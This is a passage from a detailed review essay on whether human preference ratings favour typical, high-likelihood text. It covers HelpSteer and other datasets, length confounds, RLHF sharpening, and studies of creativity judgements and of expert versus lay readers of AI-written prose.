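In HelpSteer, a single rater scored each response independently, and Zhang and colleagues formed the pairs afterwards. Their model also requires one response in each pair to have a higher helpfulness score, so it excludes ties. HelpSteer has enough responses for roughly 55,000 pairs, but about half are missing from the analysis, presumably mostly because of ties. Equally correct responses probably tied on helpfulness more often than not, and the dataset cannot show which one raters would have picked if forced to choose.

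### Whether equal correctness means equal quality

HelpSteer's guidelines define correctness as getting the facts right and covering everything the prompt asked for. Coherence is a separate score that measures whether a response is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition. It correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, and matching responses on correctness does not control for it.

Wang and colleagues, who developed HelpSteer, use likelihood to measure coherence. Their measure is perplexity under a base model, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-likelihood per token, so lower perplexity means higher average likelihood. They chose the base model partly because it could distinguish real texts from shuffled copies with an accuracy of 99.7% on legal documents and 98.5% on Reddit posts. So the quantity that Zhang and colleagues treat as typicality is one that HelpSteer's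 developers treat as a sign of quality.

However, the other scores in HelpSteer support the quality view less than this suggests. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it explains about 72.7% of the variation. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0%. The last three add almost nothing once correctness is known, so adjusting for them would probably not make α disappear. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this, since the scores are in the same dataset.

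But the scores may be too crude to capture the differences that matter. Each has only five levels, and a rater who gives two responses a 3 for correctness may still think one is a little better. Raters also disagree about the scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the same team's successor dataset, reports that agreement between raters was at first 0.47 for correctness and only 0.17 for coherence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A noisy coherence score will explain little even if coherence matters a lot. None of the scores covers tone, layout or how well a response suits the person who asked.

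Another limitation is that most of HelpSteer's prompts are business tasks, such as summarising, rewriting or extracting information from a document. Conventional wording may be part of what makes a business summary good, so the estimate of α may not carry over to jokes.

### Length

Average log-likelihood tends to rise with length, and the regression on HelpSteer includes no measure of length, so a preference for long answers could have raised α.

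Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that likelihood is hard to separate from verbosity. They trained a model on all of HelpSteer's scores, then retrained it with one score left out at a time. Leaving out coherence raised the perplexity of the model's responses only from 2.88 to 2.97, while leaving out verbosity raised it to 3.72 and made the responses about 14% shorter. Perplexity, which was meant to measure coherence, depended more on the verbosity scores in this experiment.

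Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how strongly length predicts ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one, where it appeared on the screen and 11 other features of the text. Length was the strongest predictor of the 12 text features. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for similarity to the prompt and 1.6 for the absence of faults such as unfinished sentences. The scores in a typical conversation spanned 52 points, so length left most of the differences unexplained.

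Length could therefore inflate α, but it probably doesn't account for all of α. The effect of length fell to 1.8 points when people in PRISM compared two responses from the same model, and all of HelpSteer's responses came from one model. Chen and colleagues also found that people saw longer responses as more factual. If HelpSteer's raters did too, matching on correctness has already removed some of length's effect.

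A rough calculation also suggests that length is unlikely to explain the whole effect. An odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation of likelihood corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between likelihood and helpfulness. In HelpSteer, the correlation between length and helpfulness is about 0.20, so length would have to be almost perfectly correlated with average likelihood to produce the whole effect. The comparison is approximate because the length correlation pools responses to different prompts and the regression leaves out ties.

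The strength of the preference for length also varies between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and found that length and three other simple features each had only a weak effect on its own. For medical questions, however, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning responses were systematically longer than the losing ones, although they were no better on the criteria that matter for patients' safety.

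A preference for length isn't always a bias, either. In the original pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tests ways of assessing quality, the longer response was also the better one 99.3% of the time. People picked the better response in about 67% of their comparisons, but nobody could tell from those choices whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then had a model rewrite responses to reverse which was longer, but they caution that rewriting may also change the quality. Adjusting for length in HelpSteer would raise the same difficulty, because longer answers may have higher likelihood and also be more complete and helpful.

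### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset. Most of the datasets have no separate scores for correctness, so they counted how often the preferred response was the more likely one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred response was likelier |
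|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | People | about 52–56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | about 58–60% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | about 56–61% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | about 59–62% |

The ranges cover the five base models. Zhang and colleagues write that the rates exceed chance by 4 to 12 percentage points, but their chart shows smaller gaps for the summaries, where the lowest rate appears to be 51.6%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so that result could be due to chance.

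Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 consist entirely of human judgments. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so its rate is not evidence of a human preference, and AI judges may have their own taste for text they find easy to predict, according to work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*

The weak result for summaries counts against the claim that typicality bias is pervasive, because TL;DR records people's direct choices between two texts. Summaries also probably vary less in length than chatbot responses, so a preference for length would raise the rate less. However, a summary can be plainly wrong or incomplete, so the two in a pair may differ in quality, and Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to matter most when quality is tied.

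These rates were calculated without any controls. If better responses tend to be likelier, raters who judged only quality would also produce rates above 50%. In HelpSteer2, the two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, which included human writers and models ranging from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. A response from a stronger model may be both better and more predictable.

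Length is a less likely explanation for HelpSteer2's rate, because its correlation with helpfulness in that dataset is only 0.08. Correctness is much more likely, with a correlation of 0.94. HelpSteer2 has the same five scores as the original dataset, and at least three raters scored each response, so Zhang and colleagues could have repeated their matched test on better data. But correctness and helpfulness are so closely correlated that the test might have had few pairs that were equally correct but not equally helpful.

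### How much an α of 0.57 would sharpen a model

Even if the α of 0.57 is accurate and reflects only a preference for typical text, its effect on a tuned model still depends on a mismatch in units. The regression uses the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula γ = 1 + α/β uses the total log-likelihood.

Ignoring the mismatch gives a γ of 6.7 at a β of 0.1. HelpSteer's responses average about 500 characters, or somewhat over 100 tokens. If raters respond to the average log-likelihood per token, γ for a response of 100 tokens is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06.

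Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it greatly changes the prediction. The table applies both values to four equally good responses of the same length. The last column uses the per-token version with a β of 0.005, the value Wang and colleagues used to train a comparison model with RLHF.

| Response | Base model | Units ignored (γ = 6.7) | Per token (γ = 1.06) | Per token, β = 0.005 (γ = 2.1) |
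|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 87% | 41% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 12% |
| Fourth | 10% | 0.01% | 9% | 3% |

HelpSteer's ratings rule out the larger exponent for responses of this length. One standard deviation of likelihood is a gap of about 0.62 per token, or 62 over 100 tokens. If raters gave 0.57 points of reward for each unit of that total, the likelier response would gain 35 points. The odds in its favour would then be more than a thousand trillion to one, but the actual odds are 1.42 to 1.

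The small exponent can still have a large effect on long responses. The four responses in the table have fairly similar probabilities, but two responses of 100 tokens can differ enormously in total likelihood. If one is a standard deviation more likely per token, it gains about 0.35 in reward, and at a β of 0.1 tuning multiplies its odds against the other by about 33. An α of 0.57 could therefore make the wording of long answers noticeably more predictable. It would do much less to make a model tell the same joke every time when the base model gives several jokes almost equal probability, which is the kind of sameness the hypothesis was meant to explain.

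If raters respond to the average, tuning would favour whatever raises it, including writing more. Part of the bias might then show up as longer responses instead of more repetitive ones.

### When the most probable text gets worse ratings

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) covered a much wider range of likelihood. Hugh Zhang, Daniel Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations of short passages, chosen to range from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a total log-likelihood of about −58, then fell. The researchers called this the likelihood trap.

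The raters were reacting to obvious differences in quality at both ends of the curve, so it is not evidence for or against a preference for typicality. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74, while a much likelier one, at −14, mostly repeated the prompt. For another prompt, about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was gibberish.

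Ordinary sampling also seldom reaches the trap. In the same study, fewer than 0.5% of the texts sampled from a version of GPT-2 were likely enough to be past the turning point. Raters of sampled responses would almost always have seen text from the rising part of the curve, and would have seemed to prefer typical text simply because the less likely responses were worse. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so they should produce less gibberish at low likelihoods, and the turning point may have moved.

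Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the fall in ratings. Improbable text carries more information, in the technical sense that it is harder to predict. Too much information makes a text hard to process, and too little makes it dull. They proposed that people prefer text with about as much information as a model's output carries on average. Such text is much less probable than the most probable text the model could write.

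To test this, they collected five ratings each for stories and news summaries that models had produced with several methods, including some that search for highly probable text. The best-rated texts and the human-written ones had probabilities clustered around the model's average, while the worst-rated were mostly far more probable. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for length. Texts within one standard deviation of the average also got significantly better ratings than those further away.

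These findings conflict with the typicality bias formula's assumption that each increase in likelihood adds the same bonus to a rating. If the formula held at every level of likelihood, raters would score a story higher for repeating itself, unless the loss in quality outweighed the bonus. HelpSteer's responses may not be likely enough to show where ratings start to fall, because the model wrote them by ordinary sampling with the least probable words excluded.

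Ratings can rise slightly as text becomes less predictable. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that reviewers of 8,005 conference submissions gave higher average scores to papers with higher perplexity. The correlation was only 0.03 or a little more, depending on the model, but less predictable papers were also more likely to be among the top 5% and to win awards. The papers were not matched for quality, and reviewers look for new results, so less predictable papers may have scored higher because they had more to report.

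## Whether evaluators mark down original ideas

Research on how managers choose among employees' proposals and how scientists score one another's grant applications is more relevant to raters' work than experiments with shapes and faces, because raters also have to understand an idea before they can judge it.

### Two experiments on uncertainty

People often say they want creative ideas and then reject them. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) proposed that this happens because people dislike uncertainty, and nobody can be sure an original idea will work. If so, people who already feel uncertain should be especially wary of originality. Few people would admit to disliking creativity, so the researchers measured attitudes indirectly with an implicit association test.

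In this test, people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, one key is for creative words, such as "novel", and bad words, such as "vomit", and the other is for practical words and good words. In another round, creative words share a key with good words. People who associate creativity with bad things should be faster in the first round. The score is the difference in speed between the rounds, divided by how much the person's speed varies. A score above zero means a bias against creativity relative to practicality.

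The first experiment had 73 participants. The researchers made 28 of them uncertain by telling them that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and did not tell the other 45 this. The lottery group's average score was 0.15, and the other group's was −0.23.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote a short essay. Half argued that every problem has only one correct solution, and half that every problem has more than one. The one-solution essay was meant to make students less tolerant of uncertainty, and that group's scores averaged 0.07, against −0.16 for the other group. All the students then read about a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, which cools the foot and reduces blisters. On a seven-point scale, the one-solution group rated the shoe's creativity at 5.06 and the other group at 5.76, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

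When the researchers asked about creativity directly, the groups in each experiment gave similar answers, and 95% of the people in the two uncertain groups rated it positively. Raters who sincerely say they value originality could therefore still mark it down.

The shoe rating is weaker evidence than it looks. Students judged only one idea, so the one-solution essay may have made them harsher about ideas in general, and an ordinary shoe might have lost just as many points. They also rated how creative the shoe was, not whether they would choose it. The implicit scores accounted for only about an eighth of the essay's effect on the ratings.

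### Later tests

No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared. The closest study, *Why Reject Creative Ideas?* (Lee, Chang and Choi, 2017), tested 192 South Korean students and used fear to create uncertainty. Each student watched a scene from a horror film, a news report about child abuse that provoked anger, or a cheerful wedding scene. They then took the implicit test and rated the creativity of two ideas, a network of self-driving vehicles and a road that generates electricity from footsteps. The frightened students rated the ideas about half a standard deviation lower than the others did.

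Their implicit scores also resembled those in the earlier experiments:

| Source of uncertainty | Uncertain group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| One-solution essay | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Frightening film | 0.08 | −0.15 (angry), −0.20 (happy) |

Scores varied so much between people that none of the three averages in the uncertain groups is reliably above zero on its own. The experiments are better evidence that uncertainty weakens a preference for creativity than that it makes people dislike creativity. Lee and colleagues also didn't include ordinary ideas for comparison.

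Mastria, Agnoli and Corazza (2019), in *How does emotion influence the creativity evaluation of exogenous alternative ideas?*, included ordinary ideas as well as creative ones. They showed 55 students pleasant, neutral or violent pictures and asked them to rate the creativity of 252 uses for everyday objects. A bicycle, for example, could be a means of transport, a slide or a chandelier. The violent pictures lowered ratings only for moderately creative uses, such as the slide. If bad feelings turned people against creativity, ratings should have fallen most for the most creative uses, such as the chandelier.

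Other researchers have looked for hidden preferences in how people move a computer mouse. Each person moves the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two options in the upper corners. If the path bends towards the other option, the researchers infer that it also attracted the person. *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (2024) reports two such experiments, each with 51 adults, who chose between a traditional and a creative use for an object. Their movements leaned strongly towards the traditional use. This could reflect habit more than dislike of creative uses, since people who have eaten with a spoon for decades will think of eating first.

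Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *The innovation bias* and found the opposite for innovative products. In four preregistered experiments with 272 recruits in total, people chose between a current product and a newer or older one, such as a car and a self-driving car, or a car and a carriage. The path bent more towards the rejected option when people chose the car over the self-driving car than when they chose the self-driving car. The difference was large, at 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. People also picked the newer product more often in three of the four experiments.

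Reis and colleagues suggest that people distrust creative ideas because nobody knows whether they will work, whereas an innovative product is already known to work. This would reconcile their results with those of Mueller and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why people were also more attracted to the carriage than to the ordinary car. Carriages and self-driving cars are both less familiar than ordinary cars, and a separate group had judged the old and new products to be moderately typical of their kind. The results therefore fit a preference for the slightly unusual better than a preference for the familiar, at least when the choice has no consequences.

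### Ideas that people have met before

*Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* (Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch, 2023) tested whether people rate an idea higher because they have come across it before. In the first study, 210 engineers and marketing staff at a large car manufacturer each read ten ideas, said how familiar they were with each, and rated its value. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity went with a value rating about 0.2 points higher. The analysis allowed for some ideas being better than others and some employees rating more generously. But employees may have paid more attention to ideas they already liked, so liking could have led to familiarity.

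In the second study, the same employees saw one of the ten ideas, chosen at random, a second time. Their average rating of its value rose from 2.59 to 3.57. That is a suspiciously large effect for a single extra reading, and the study had no control group. Employees may have become more generous as they went on, or assumed that an idea mattered because the researchers asked about it twice.

The third study was an experiment at a German university. The 283 students read an idea about bicycles, spent a few minutes on unrelated puzzles, and then rated either the same idea or a different one of similar value. Students who had already seen the idea rated it about 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.02). The effect is modest, but familiarity is the likely cause because the researchers assigned the ideas at random.

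This result does not show that people prefer conventional ideas, because a strange idea could gain as much from a second reading as an ordinary one. Greul and colleagues distinguish objective novelty, which is how new an idea is to a field or an organisation, from subjective novelty, which is how new it is to the person judging it. A manager whose team spent a year on an invention knows it well, even if it is new to the field.

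A base model's log-likelihood is much closer to measuring novelty to the world than novelty to the rater, because it depends on what a vast number of people have written and not on who the rater is. The mugging pun has a high likelihood even if the rater has never heard it, and a family's private joke has a low likelihood even if the rater grew up with it. People are more likely to have met common things, so the two kinds of novelty should be related on average. Greul and colleagues' experiment supports the typicality bias view only to the extent that this relation holds.

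### Novel proposals in a grant competition

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured both kinds of novelty in a real competition for research funding at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 accomplished researchers, who each scored about 15 proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

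To measure novelty to the world, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of published research. Like log-likelihood, this measure compares a new text with a large body of earlier writing, but it covers only the subject matter, not the wording.

Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, on which the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, is therefore misleading. This hump resembles the one in Berlyne's theory, and Zhang and colleagues' formula cannot produce it.

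Unfamiliarity with a proposal's subject had the opposite effect. Reviewers scored proposals about a point higher when the subject was furthest from their own research than when it was closest. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. Knowing a subject well therefore affects ratings differently from having seen a particular idea before, which raised ratings in Greul and colleagues' experiment. A programmer who rates answers about programming may be harder on conventional answers than a novice would be, because the programmer notices more of their faults.

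The finding on distance is stronger than the finding on novelty, because the random assignment of proposals to reviewers makes it a true experiment. Researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing the rest of it, so Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the length and the applicant's publication record, which left them with only 689 of their 2,130 scores.

### Whether the penalty is a mistake

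Reviewers may be right to mark down very novel proposals, because many of them fail. Suppose a conventional project would reliably produce results worth 5 points, while an original one has a one in five chance of producing results worth 20 points and otherwise produces nothing. The original project is worth 4 points on average, so a reviewer would be right to prefer the conventional one, even though only the original one could lead to a breakthrough. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that novel proposals have lower expected value.

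To settle whether evaluators mark down original ideas, researchers need to know how the ideas turned out. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) compared circus professionals' predictions about new acts with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. The 339 professionals watched videos of the acts and predicted how much audiences would like, share and pay for them, according to Louise Lee's (2016) article for Stanford's business school.

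Managers tended to undervalue novel acts compared with conventional ones. Performers judged other performers' acts more accurately than managers did, mainly because they recognised which novel acts would succeed, but they overrated their own acts. Some novel acts did badly, so some caution was justified, but managers were more cautious than the audiences' reactions warranted. Most of the managers had once been performers, so a lack of experience does not explain their errors.

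*The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn't a Boss, but Coworkers* (Government Executive, 2016) reports that managers were also no better than people with no circus background at predicting an act's success. Berg suggests that both groups may rely too much on what has succeeded before, while performers, who spend time thinking up new possibilities, can see more ways for an act to work.

He tested this explanation by randomly assigning people either to invent products or to describe criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already evaluated. The people who had invented products were more likely to rank the best idea first. However, the best idea was also highly novel, so the exercise may just have made them favor novelty. A fairer test would include some sets in which the best idea was the conventional one.

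If the explanation is right, raters of chatbot responses are more like the managers. They typically apply guidelines on what makes a good response without first trying to write one themselves.

### Uncertainty without risk

The risk of personal loss is a common reason to avoid original ideas, but it hardly applies to raters. A manager who backs a strange idea may waste money and damage their reputation, while a rater loses nothing if a user finds an odd answer useless.

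Unlike a proposal, a response is also often a finished piece of work. Raters can tell at once whether a joke is funny, much as Reis and colleagues' participants knew that self-driving cars exist. But they can't tell whether an unusual plan for saving a failing shop would work. If raters penalize original ideas because they doubt the ideas will work, they should mark down unusual advice more than unusual jokes. That would count against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that typicality matters most in creative writing.

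Raters may still be unsure what the user wanted or how much weight to give originality. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) cites findings that the same person can score an identical text differently on two occasions, and that this inconsistency grows as the task gets harder. The usual instruction to pick the better response, like the one-solution essay, also implies that there is a single right choice. Mueller and colleagues suspect that asking evaluators for the single "best" idea biases them against creative ones.

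Raters also have to consider what other raters will choose when an employer checks whether their choices agree. Research by Wayne Johnson, described by the University of Utah, found that opinions of films and companies vary more the more unconventional they are. Boudreau and colleagues found no such spread in the scores of novel grant proposals, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Where it does, choosing an unusual response is risky for a rater whose work depends on matching the majority. A rater who prefers the cold brew joke may then pick the mugging joke because other raters probably will, and the preference data will record a taste for typical text that the rater does not have.

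## Whether expert and lay readers want different writing

If ordinary readers like conventional writing more than trained readers do, the strength of typicality bias in preference data depends partly on who rates the texts. Researchers have compared the two groups mostly by asking them to choose between human-written and model-written texts.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart. Nature Asia (2024) describes a second experiment, in which 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. People who were told nothing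 about who wrote the poems rated the imitations higher. People who were told that the poems came from an AI marked them down, regardless of who had written them.

Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the imitations because they were more direct and easier to understand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less impressed in his reply, *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), which reviewed both experiments. But one critic's opinion doesn't show how experts as a group would have chosen.

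### The same excerpts, two kinds of reader

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave expert and lay readers the same choices. The experts were 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes, and the lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. The 28 writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They worked from identical instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the excerpt's content. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they chose the one closer to the author's style.

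For quality, the odds ratio in favour of AI text was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. These figures make the gap look larger than it was because they divide the odds of picking an AI excerpt by the odds of picking a human one. Readers had to pick one or the other, so each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of picking the AI excerpt. Trained readers therefore chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not the 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would imply.

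The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The trained readers then switched to preferring the AI excerpts for quality (odds ratio 1.87), and the general readers' odds ratio rose to 5.42. The table shows each odds ratio as the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| Question | Models | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
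| Better written | Prompted | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompted | 29% | 51% |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The fine-tuned results rest on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, though the researchers compared each with three human-written excerpts. These results also cover fewer authors and a single model, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change.

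Trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about the quality of prompted excerpts was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. For excerpts from fine-tuned models, it rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers. General readers leaned towards AI text on average but hardly agreed about which AI excerpts were better than the excerpts they were compared with.

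Tuning with β at 0.1 would still turn this 57 to 43 preference into about 95 to 5. Such slight preferences may be common, since Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred those written by AI.

### The reasons readers gave

Both groups had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the explanations from a version of the experiment with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. The general readers praised excerpts that flowed well, were better organised or were "easier to follow". One, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, complained that the sentences were unbearably long. The writers gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the general readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the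 imagery and how the text conveyed a character's motives.

The reasons general readers gave are consistent with Porter and Machery's suggestion about poetry. They also fit a preference for easy-to-read text better than a preference for typical text.

Trained readers also sometimes preferred text that was easier to read. One writer, interviewed after learning that they had preferred some AI excerpts, admitted to having looked mainly for readability and worried about choosing "the easier as opposed to the more unique". One standard for calling a preference a bias is that the reader withdraws it, and this writer came close to doing so. However, learning that AI wrote the excerpts could by itself have prompted the regret.

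In this version, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant after fine-tuning. By majority vote, trained readers preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs and general readers in 69%. The difference was significant in the version with 516 general readers, so a gap probably remains, but it is much smaller than with prompted models.

### Two profiles of taste

Studies that compare AI stories with human ones often disagree. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained raters picked the human story as more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated AI and human stories about equally on most qualities, but rated the AI stories higher on elaboration and authenticity.

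Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such conflicts arise largely because readers value different things. They combined five earlier datasets, with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 raters, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, readability, range of themes and changes in mood. For each rater, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories the rater would prefer, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. They then grouped raters whose models relied on similar features.

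The readers fell into two groups. Most of the lay readers were in the group that cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most of the experts were in the other, which cared more about the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and the emotional tone. Students of creative writing were spread across both. The researchers grouped the readers without using any information about their expertise, so they did not build in the match between group and expertise.

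But the two kinds of reader judged different texts. Of the 101 raters, 68 were business students who judged film synopses of about 80 words, half by ordinary human writers and half by a small model. The experts judged longer work, and the human-written texts in their comparisons came from the novelist Patricio Pron or from *The New Yorker*. A feature helps to predict choices only if it varies among the stories, so the profiles may partly reflect the stories instead of the readers. The raw preferences have the same problem. The business students preferred the AI text 58% of the time and the experts who read the *New Yorker* stories only 2% of the time, but those experts were comparing AI text with much stronger human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a difference in taste, because both groups judged the same excerpts.

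### When novices agree with experts

Psychologists often measure creativity by asking experts. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s, experts in a field independently score a set of works using only their own sense of what is creative. Their scores usually agree well. The method also works for stories when experts answer more specific questions. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten creative-writing experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. They agreed moderately on single tests, with an agreement score of 0.41, and their total scores for a story correlated at 0.69.

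Because experts are expensive, researchers have tried using novices. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 published poets and 106 students score the creativity of 205 science-fiction poems, each based on a three-line form of haiku. Individual poets agreed with one another more than individual students did. For panels of ten, the estimated reliability of the average score was 0.80 for poets and 0.58 for students, which implies that two poets' scores typically correlated at about 0.3 and two students' at about 0.12. The full group of students still had a higher reliability than the full group of poets, 0.94 against 0.83, because an average over a hundred people is steady even when each person is erratic.

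The students' and poets' average scores correlated at only 0.22. Correcting for random error raises the correlation only to about 0.25, so the students as a group had a standard that was mostly different from the poets'. A large preference dataset likewise pools many people who each agree only slightly with the rest, so adding more lay raters would not bring it closer to expert taste.

Experts and novices sometimes agree more closely. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) found a correlation of 0.71 between their scores for short stories by students. Very short poems may give a novice too little to judge, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a story makes sense and holds their interest.

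Novices who know or care about a field also judge work more like experts do. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with one another and gave scores that correlated significantly with experts' scores. In Amabile's early work with children's collages, art teachers' scores correlated with artists' scores at 0.65, compared with 0.44 for psychologists' scores. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed such studies in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be poor judges of creativity, but that people with some expertise could be a workable compromise.

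Non-experts may recognise originality without valuing it as experts do. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Hekkert and van Wieringen of student art, in which experts and interested non-experts gave related scores for originality but unrelated scores for quality. If the same is true of writing, a lay rater could see that the cold brew joke is more original and still think the mugging joke is better.

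### Why trained readers judge differently

Trained readers may notice merits and faults that others miss. When two of them independently judged an imitation of the memoirist Cheryl Strayed, both gave the same image, a tulip-shaped pot, as a reason for their choice. This agreement suggests they were responding to something in the text. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that judges can agree closely and still apply the wrong standard.

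Shared schooling could produce the same agreement. Almost all of the 28 trained readers held or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, many from the same few programmes. They also wrote the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the motto of these programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. In line with both mottos, the trained readers praised distinctive narrators, and two criticised the same excerpt, an imitation of Annie Ernaux, for explaining too much. Readers trained in another tradition, such as editors of romance novels, might agree with one another just as closely but prefer different excerpts.

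Loyalty to a house style can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same readers preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to their own colleagues'. The models were trained on work by prize-winning authors, so the readers may still have been favoring conventions they had been taught to admire.

Trained readers may also be tired of certain patterns. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through a program that detects AI writing. Among prompted excerpts, trained readers strongly penalized those that looked more like AI writing, but general readers did not. The detector flagged 97% of prompted excerpts and only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also largely removed the trained readers' penalty. Cliché density accounted for only about 16% of the penalty.

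These results fit fatigue and better perception equally well, because a cliché can be both a fault and a pattern that a reader has met too often. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have general readers read dozens of AI excerpts before judging any. If their choices then moved towards those of the trained readers, familiarity would explain at least part of the gap. The original experiment may already contain some evidence, because trained readers made about 51 comparisons each and general readers about 18. Chakrabarty and colleagues could check whether the penalty grew as the trained readers made more comparisons.

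Effort is another possible cause. The trained readers earned $7.50 for each comparison of quality, and the general readers about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but that is little time to read two excerpts of up to 450 words. Graf and Landwehr's theory predicts that hurried readers will like easy text more, whatever their training.

Whether the lay preference is a problem depends on what the ratings are for. Kaufman and colleagues observe that a film studio forecasting ticket sales may learn more from ordinary filmgoers than from critics. Developers who want to please ordinary users may likewise learn more from lay raters than from experts.

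### AI text is not the same as typical text

A reader who prefers AI text does not necessarily prefer typical text. The name "Elias", for example, is typical of AI stories but rare in human fiction. Readers may also prefer an AI excerpt because it is clearer or has fewer awkward sentences.

The fine-tuning results count against the simplest version of the typicality bias view, in which general readers choose AI text because they like clichés. Fine-tuning removed much of the stock phrasing, yet general readers chose the AI excerpts more often than before. The fine-tuned excerpts might still have been more predictable than the human ones in other ways, but Chakrabarty and colleagues measured clichés and detectability, not log-likelihood.

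Marco and colleagues included predictability among their 17 features, and it was about equally important in both profiles. This may mean that lay readers pay no more attention to typicality than experts do, but the importance score doesn't show whether readers favour or avoid predictable stories. The two groups could have opposite preferences and the same score.

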